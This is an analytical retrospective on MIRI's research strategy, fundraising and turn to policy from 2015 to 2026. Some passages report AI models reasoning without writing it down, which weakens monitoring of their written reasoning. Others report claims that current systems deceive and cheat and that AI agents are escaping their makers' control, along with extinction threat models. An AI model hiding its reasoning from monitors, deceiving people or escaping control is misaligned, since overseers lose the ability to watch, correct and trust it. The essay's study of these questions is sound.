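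The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. They made an exception for a paper on machine-checked reasoning, which one reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have produced. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to one to three years' work by an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student". It made a smaller grant than it had considered because of its reservations about the research, but it still made one, partly because it wasn't sure of its own judgement.

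Its advisers also strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They were in effect rejecting Soares's claim that neither the architecture nor the date mattered. Ten years later, deep learning is behind all the leading systems, so their prediction matters more now than the remark about the student.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. That is plausible for unfamiliar mathematics, but it also meant that donors could learn very little from a bad review. In a comment on a MIRI fundraising appeal that October, one sceptical reader said he had bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable, a bet he lost.

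In the same appeal, Soares answered the criticism by saying that MIRI doubted anyone could align advanced AI without more principled methods than machine learning then offered. He wanted to inspire such methods so that the first general systems would be ones people could align. This differed from his 2015 claim, which was that the research would help with any architecture. Research meant to change the architecture achieves much less if engineers ignore it.

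In 2017, Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that the part of agent foundations concerned with reliable reasoning would significantly help people build aligned systems, if it reached maturity and little other alignment research took place. Allowing for other research, he lowered this to 10%. He thought it more promising to train machines to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which is much closer to what companies later did.

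Soares replied that seemingly small mistakes early in a design can make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to an early-1970s decision about how the programming language C stores text, which is still a major source of security flaws. The comparison shows why early understanding is valuable, but only if it concerns the design engineers actually adopt.

### Logical induction

The best-known result of agent foundations deals with logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but real reasoners don't. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone could know exactly how the machine works but not have had time to calculate which chute the ball will fall into.

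In September 2016 MIRI (2016) announced "Logical induction", a method for learning to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The prices must not allow any trader with an efficiently computable strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

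Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that an algorithm can meet this condition. In the long run, its probabilities become consistent with one another, and it learns patterns that an efficient strategy could exploit, often well before it can prove them. For instance, if no quick method can predict very distant digits of π, the algorithm will learn to give each possible digit a probability of about one in ten. It is a solution in principle and is far too slow for practical use.

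The result is good evidence that MIRI's problems were tractable. Open Philanthropy (2017) received a very positive review of the result from an outstanding machine-learning researcher and gave MIRI a much larger grant. Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance, but it now had more reason to think the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

Logical induction did not show how a computer could find diamond in its world-model. In 2015 Soares had set what he called a very ambitious benchmark, which was to develop by 2020 a version of AIXI that could reason about a world that included itself. He considered logical induction a promising step towards this, but MIRI announced no such theory in its 2020 update.

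### The changes of direction from 2016 to 2020

MIRI had begun to plan for a particular architecture before it announced logical induction. In August 2016 it said that about half its research effort would go to a programme led by Jessica Taylor, which assumed that advanced systems would resemble the machine learning of the day (MIRI, 2016). Part of the aim was to interest more machine-learning researchers in alignment. But the decision also suggests that MIRI did not want to rely entirely on results meant to help with any design.

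In 2017 MIRI changed direction again and made engineering-heavy research, which it mostly kept unpublished, its main focus. MIRI (2020) explained in an end-of-year update that Soares had hoped to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks and the method behind the rest of the field's rapid progress.

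Soares wrote in the update that this project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Very little of the work is public, so outsiders can't settle the question.

His verdict applies to the 2017 programme, not to agent foundations, which continued. The same update describes two new pieces of theory. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames deal with how to divide a situation into an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be false. A MIRI employee later corrected a reader who thought MIRI had given up on agent foundations.

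MIRI (2024) reported that it had kept its agent foundations team the same size in 2021 and 2022, without trying to expand it. It also reported that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. By then, MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research.

### Timing

In 2020 Soares wrote that the alignment field was "working under a deadline", and that if work went slowly enough it was better to give up and try something else. In the autumn of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on how many years away artificial general intelligence was. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6. One person answered 52.

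Soares could say that this does not contradict his 2015 post, because a theorem is true whether powerful AI arrives in ten years or a hundred, but someone still has to prove it in time. His own precedents involved decades of work after Shannon and centuries of confusion before Kolmogorov. With a median forecast of nine years, MIRI could not count on having that long, so the date mattered a great deal to whether its strategy could work.

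### What developers understand now

*MIRI's Approach* warned that people might build superintelligent machines without understanding them, and noted that many researchers were already working on tools to make neural networks transparent. This work, now called interpretability, has grown a great deal, but two leading teams have lowered their immediate ambitions. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to more directly useful problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had mainly aimed to fully understand how models work and now prioritizes research likely to help with safety within 18 months.

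One reason for the hurry is that models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 can do this much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens the suggestion, made to MIRI in 2023, that developers could keep control of AI by having it reason in readable text.

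Researchers can now do some of what Soares wanted for the diamond-making computer. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an early result, an improved tool for identifying the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Such a tool may show that a model is representing carbon, but that falls far short of measuring how much diamond a predicted future contains.

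Cammarata is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in models with trillions of internal values. He calls this a working hypothesis. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

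Part of the gap may come from what each of them counts as understanding, since knowing what one neuron responds to doesn't explain how millions of neurons together produce a plan. Soares wanted programmers to have that explanation before they built a powerful system, while the interpretability teams are trying to work it out from networks that companies have already trained.

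## The plans for money, staff and purely technical work

The research Soares described needed more people than MIRI employed. For the 2015 fundraiser, he set five targets instead of one and told donors what MIRI would do at each. MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than in any earlier fundraiser. That met the first two targets but fell far short of the other three.

| Target | What the money would buy | What followed |
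|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | One to three more researchers, for a team of six to eight | A team of six by the end of 2015 |
| $500,000 | About ten core researchers, one or two type theorists, summer visits by professors | About eleven research staff by late 2017; no type theorist by mid-2016; a three-week colloquium instead of the visits |
| $1.5 million | A specialist recruiter, higher salaries, a worldwide search for mathematicians | Target missed |
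| $3 million | Better equipment, conferences, programming tournaments, larger reserves | Target missed |
| $6 million | A second research team with a different approach | Target missed; a new programme inside MIRI from 2017 |

Meeting the $1.5 million target would have changed whom MIRI could hire. Until then it had relied on people who found it on their own. MIRI admitted in *Target 3* (2015) that it had also lost candidates who wanted to support a family on one income.

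### The promised hires

Malo Bourgon (2016), then MIRI's second-in-command, reported that the research team doubled from three to six during 2015. The fundraiser contributed little to this growth. Of the four researchers who joined that year, one had started in March and two had accepted jobs before the fundraiser opened. The fourth, Scott Garrabrant, who later worked on logical induction, arrived afterwards. The money did let MIRI start paying its research associates, who worked from other institutions and had mostly been volunteers.

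MIRI did not bring in type theorists on schedule. Type theory underlies many of the programs that check mathematical proofs. MIRI wanted to study programs that reason about programs like themselves, and *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) explained that the existing tools could not yet do this. A year later the job was still open, though an intern was working on the project and MIRI had held a workshop on it. The plan for visiting professors became a colloquium that brought in more than fifty researchers for shorter stays, arguably a better result than MIRI had promised.

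MIRI (2019) announced that a new hire in February 2020 would bring its research staff to 20, nine more than at the end of 2017. It therefore had about eleven in late 2017, roughly two years after donors had paid for ten. The eleven may include engineers as well as core researchers. Departures were an obstacle as well as money. MIRI (2017) reported spending about $1.9 million that year, less than the $2.1 million to $2.5 million it had forecast, because more researchers left than it had expected.

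### The second team

When a reader asked what the second team would work on, Soares said he had not decided. One candidate was the researcher Paul Christiano's approach, which would try to reduce alignment to predicting human behaviour reliably. Another was work that would appeal to mainstream AI or security professionals. The reader, who expected the first general AI to be a neural network, wanted a team to study what would happen when such a network became very powerful with values slightly different from ours. With hindsight, the reader's proposal was better than either of Soares's examples, because it focused on the technology that companies went on to use.

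MIRI never set up the kind of separate team it had described, but in 2017 it presented its new research directions as a way of carrying out the 2015 idea of running several programmes at once. By 2019 it was spending around $6 million a year and had become roughly the organisation that Soares had hoped to start building with a single $6 million fundraiser. But by 2020 he and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the new research programme.

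### Ten million dollars now or twenty million later

In *Why Now Matters*, Soares wrote that he would very likely choose $10 million immediately over $20 million in five years. By that comparison, a donor who waited five years would have to earn about 15% a year on the money to do as much good. Soares preferred the earlier money because he expected large new funders and believed that early growth would let MIRI influence a field that had not yet settled on its methods.

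The forecast about money was right. MIRI received $1.58 million in contributions in 2015. In 2020 it reported about four times as much, with $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. In May 2021, under six years after Soares's post, MIRI announced two cryptocurrency gifts totaling almost exactly $20 million in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. An anonymous investor gave $15.6 million, and Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave $4.4 million.

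Soares was less accurate about where the money would come from. He mentioned two American government bodies, the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA, but MIRI's large gifts came from private donors. Money has also gone to parts of the field that hardly existed in 2015. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes political action committees concerned with AI safety as a major funding force in that year's American elections. The committees' main opponent had started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the latest quarter.

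The claim about influence is much harder to test, because nobody can observe what MIRI would have done with $10 million in 2015, more than six times its income that year. MIRI had trouble filling posts, so it would probably have spent the money slowly, although the recruiting plans in the $1.5 million target might have helped it fill them.

In 2019 and 2020 MIRI spent a similar sum, nearly $14 million, mostly on staff, and the programme it cared most about failed. If the money had come earlier, the programme might have failed a few years sooner. That would still have had some value, because MIRI would have had longer to try another approach.

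Despite its early start, MIRI also failed to steer the field where Soares wanted. In its strategy update of January 2024, MIRI judged that alignment researchers were mostly working on topics that had little to do with the core difficulties. Soares could fairly reply that donors gave him much less than $10 million, but the judgement still suggests that MIRI gained little influence over the field's direction with the money it did receive.

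The $20 million arrived just as MIRI was cutting back its research. This fits Soares's view that late money is worth less. He had expected the reason to be that the field would have plenty of funding, but it was that MIRI had run short of research it believed in. Still, the gifts of 2020 and 2021 let MIRI go six years without a fundraiser and helped pay for its turn to public communication and policy. Anyone who agrees with Soares that this work now matters more than alignment research has some reason to prefer the later $20 million.

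### Why MIRI left policy to others

Soares thought policy work and international coordination were neglected, but he kept MIRI to technical research, with small exceptions. In 2015 MIRI published two case studies of scientists' attempts to control dangerous technology, one on the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering and the other on the physicist Leó Szilárd and nuclear weapons. Bourgon wrote, however, that MIRI had given outreach a lower priority.

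MIRI had only a handful of mathematicians, so it made sense for them to work on mathematics. Its 2017 plan shows that it also hoped technology would make some of the coordination unnecessary. MIRI worked backwards from a good long-term future. Humanity would need time to decide what it wanted, so someone would first have to end the period in which any careless project could cause a catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was for one careful project to get ahead of its rivals, build an aligned system with only the abilities it needed, and use that system to develop a technology that ended the danger. MIRI's research was supposed to help such a project choose a design that its developers could understand.

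The plan brought back the careful project that Soares had dropped from his 2015 case. MIRI admitted that no existing project met its conditions. The plan also relied on somebody solving alignment in time, so when MIRI stopped expecting that, it no longer had an alternative to an agreement between governments.

### The reversal

Bourgon became chief executive in 2023 and explained the new strategy in the 2024 update. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. MIRI would support this policy work by communicating with the public, and research would probably come after both.

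Bourgon gave two reasons. The first was that MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected. The second was that it had found people more willing to listen. Yudkowsky's article calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

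MIRI thought its new strategy, policy work, was "very unlikely to save us" but knew of no plan with better odds. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should find ways to make humans more intelligent before attempting technical alignment at all. In 2015 Soares had been asking donors to fund this research by people without any such enhancement.

Whether MIRI should have started policy work earlier depends on what changed in 2023. If ChatGPT created the audience for MIRI's arguments, they would have had little effect on governments in 2015. But until 2023 MIRI had mostly addressed technical people, so it had never really found out whether others would listen, and their reaction surprised it.

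### The dissent

The update includes a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, one of the MIRI staff who commented on it before publication. She accepted a short push on policy and communications but thought MIRI's longer-term advantage was in research. She wanted more experimental work and more technical work on safety standards. She also expected MIRI to achieve more by persuading government scientists and decision makers at AI companies than by making philosophical arguments to the public. MIRI has since followed part of her advice by building up a technical governance team, which studies questions such as whether governments could monitor the chips used to train AI.

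Several readers thought MIRI was giving up on research too soon. One estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. He compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, until Einstein showed it was unnecessary. He thought a solution within ten years was possible, because progress in such a field can look impossible and then come suddenly.

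That is a good argument for paying more people to try, but a weaker one against MIRI's decision. The median forecast among MIRI's researchers left only nine years, so a breakthrough that might take ten could come too late. Slowing AI down would give more time to the people he wanted to support.

Another reader had argued since 2011 that MIRI was overconfident about its ability to solve alignment quickly. He now thought MIRI was probably overconfident about how hard the problem was. He also warned that mistakes in a large public campaign could discredit everyone who called for a pause. A third complained that MIRI had demoralised young people who might have worked on the problem. Someone replied that MIRI should do what it thinks will work and not feign hope to keep others trying.

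### The book and the draft agreement

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title refers to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reported that some journalists called it essential reading while others dismissed it. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking.

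A critic commenting on the forum version of MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal quoted Clara Collier's *Asterisk* review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. Collier objected that the two had come to exactly the same conclusions even though AI now works completely differently from the systems Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, replied that the choice of technology had never been central to the argument. He thought neural networks made matters worse, because developers don't understand what they have trained.

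Another commenter accepted that powerful AI would be hard to make safe but pointed out that the book goes much further and claims that everyone would die. The commenter's point was that an unsafe machine might, for example, make a deal with people and leave them alive. Sabien answered that current systems already deceive and cheat as MIRI had predicted. That is evidence that AI is hard to make safe, which the commenter had already accepted, but much weaker evidence that everyone would die.

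MIRI published a draft treaty alongside the book. Its governance team then developed the treaty into a draft international agreement to halt work on superintelligence. Much of the detail was still missing, and MIRI said it had only begun to work out which laws would be needed to check how companies use their chips.

### The 2025 fundraiser

MIRI's first fundraiser in six years sought $6 million, with $4.4 million to come from donors and $1.6 million from a matching grant. Donors gave just over $1.8 million and MIRI secured the whole match, for a total of about $3.4 million. The amount from donors was nearly three times what they had given in the summer of 2015, but less than half of what MIRI had asked them for.

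MIRI had wondered a year earlier whether the people who used to fund its research would also fund policy and communications. The shortfall suggests that many did not, though some may just have moved on after such a long gap. The shortfall did not threaten MIRI's survival. The new money and the $10 million MIRI expected to have in reserve would together last about twenty months at its planned spending of $8 million a year.

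One reader, thinking as a donor, asked for a list of past projects with their costs and results. Sabien called agent foundations and the book clear successes, and said the research push had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. He also said that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give less of their money to MIRI. In 2015, by contrast, Soares had told donors what each sum would buy.

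MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, close to its 2020 peak of $7.7 million, but most of its work had changed since then. Roughly seven people, including Soares and Yudkowsky, worked on communications, and only a small amount of alignment research continued.

### MIRI in 2026

Soares, now MIRI's president, spends much of his time making his case in public. In September he published *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* on the news site Zeteo, which paired it with an essay by a sceptic, the technology critic Paris Marx. The next day Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies. They also recalled that Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy in Congress in January. In October, IBTimes UK (2026) reported that Soares had stopped saving for retirement because he thinks AI could cause human extinction within ten years.

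In November MIRI and the agency Don't Panic launched an advertising campaign, with a film for cinemas and outdoor advertisements planned for New York. Its website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. The first item is the claim that AI systems are already escaping their makers' control, and it cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as evidence.

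A LessWrong user, rcc (2026), objected that the film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone. rcc expected viewers to come away believing that extinction is bad, which they already believed. Another user replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know of the idea that AI might kill everyone. Both could be right about different viewers. MIRI had said the year before that it needed to hire someone to measure which arguments work.

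Governments have begun to take some interest. Hashim and Irwin report that a new American government body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October and commissioned a report on AI risks, including losing control of models. MIRI wants an international halt, which would go much further.
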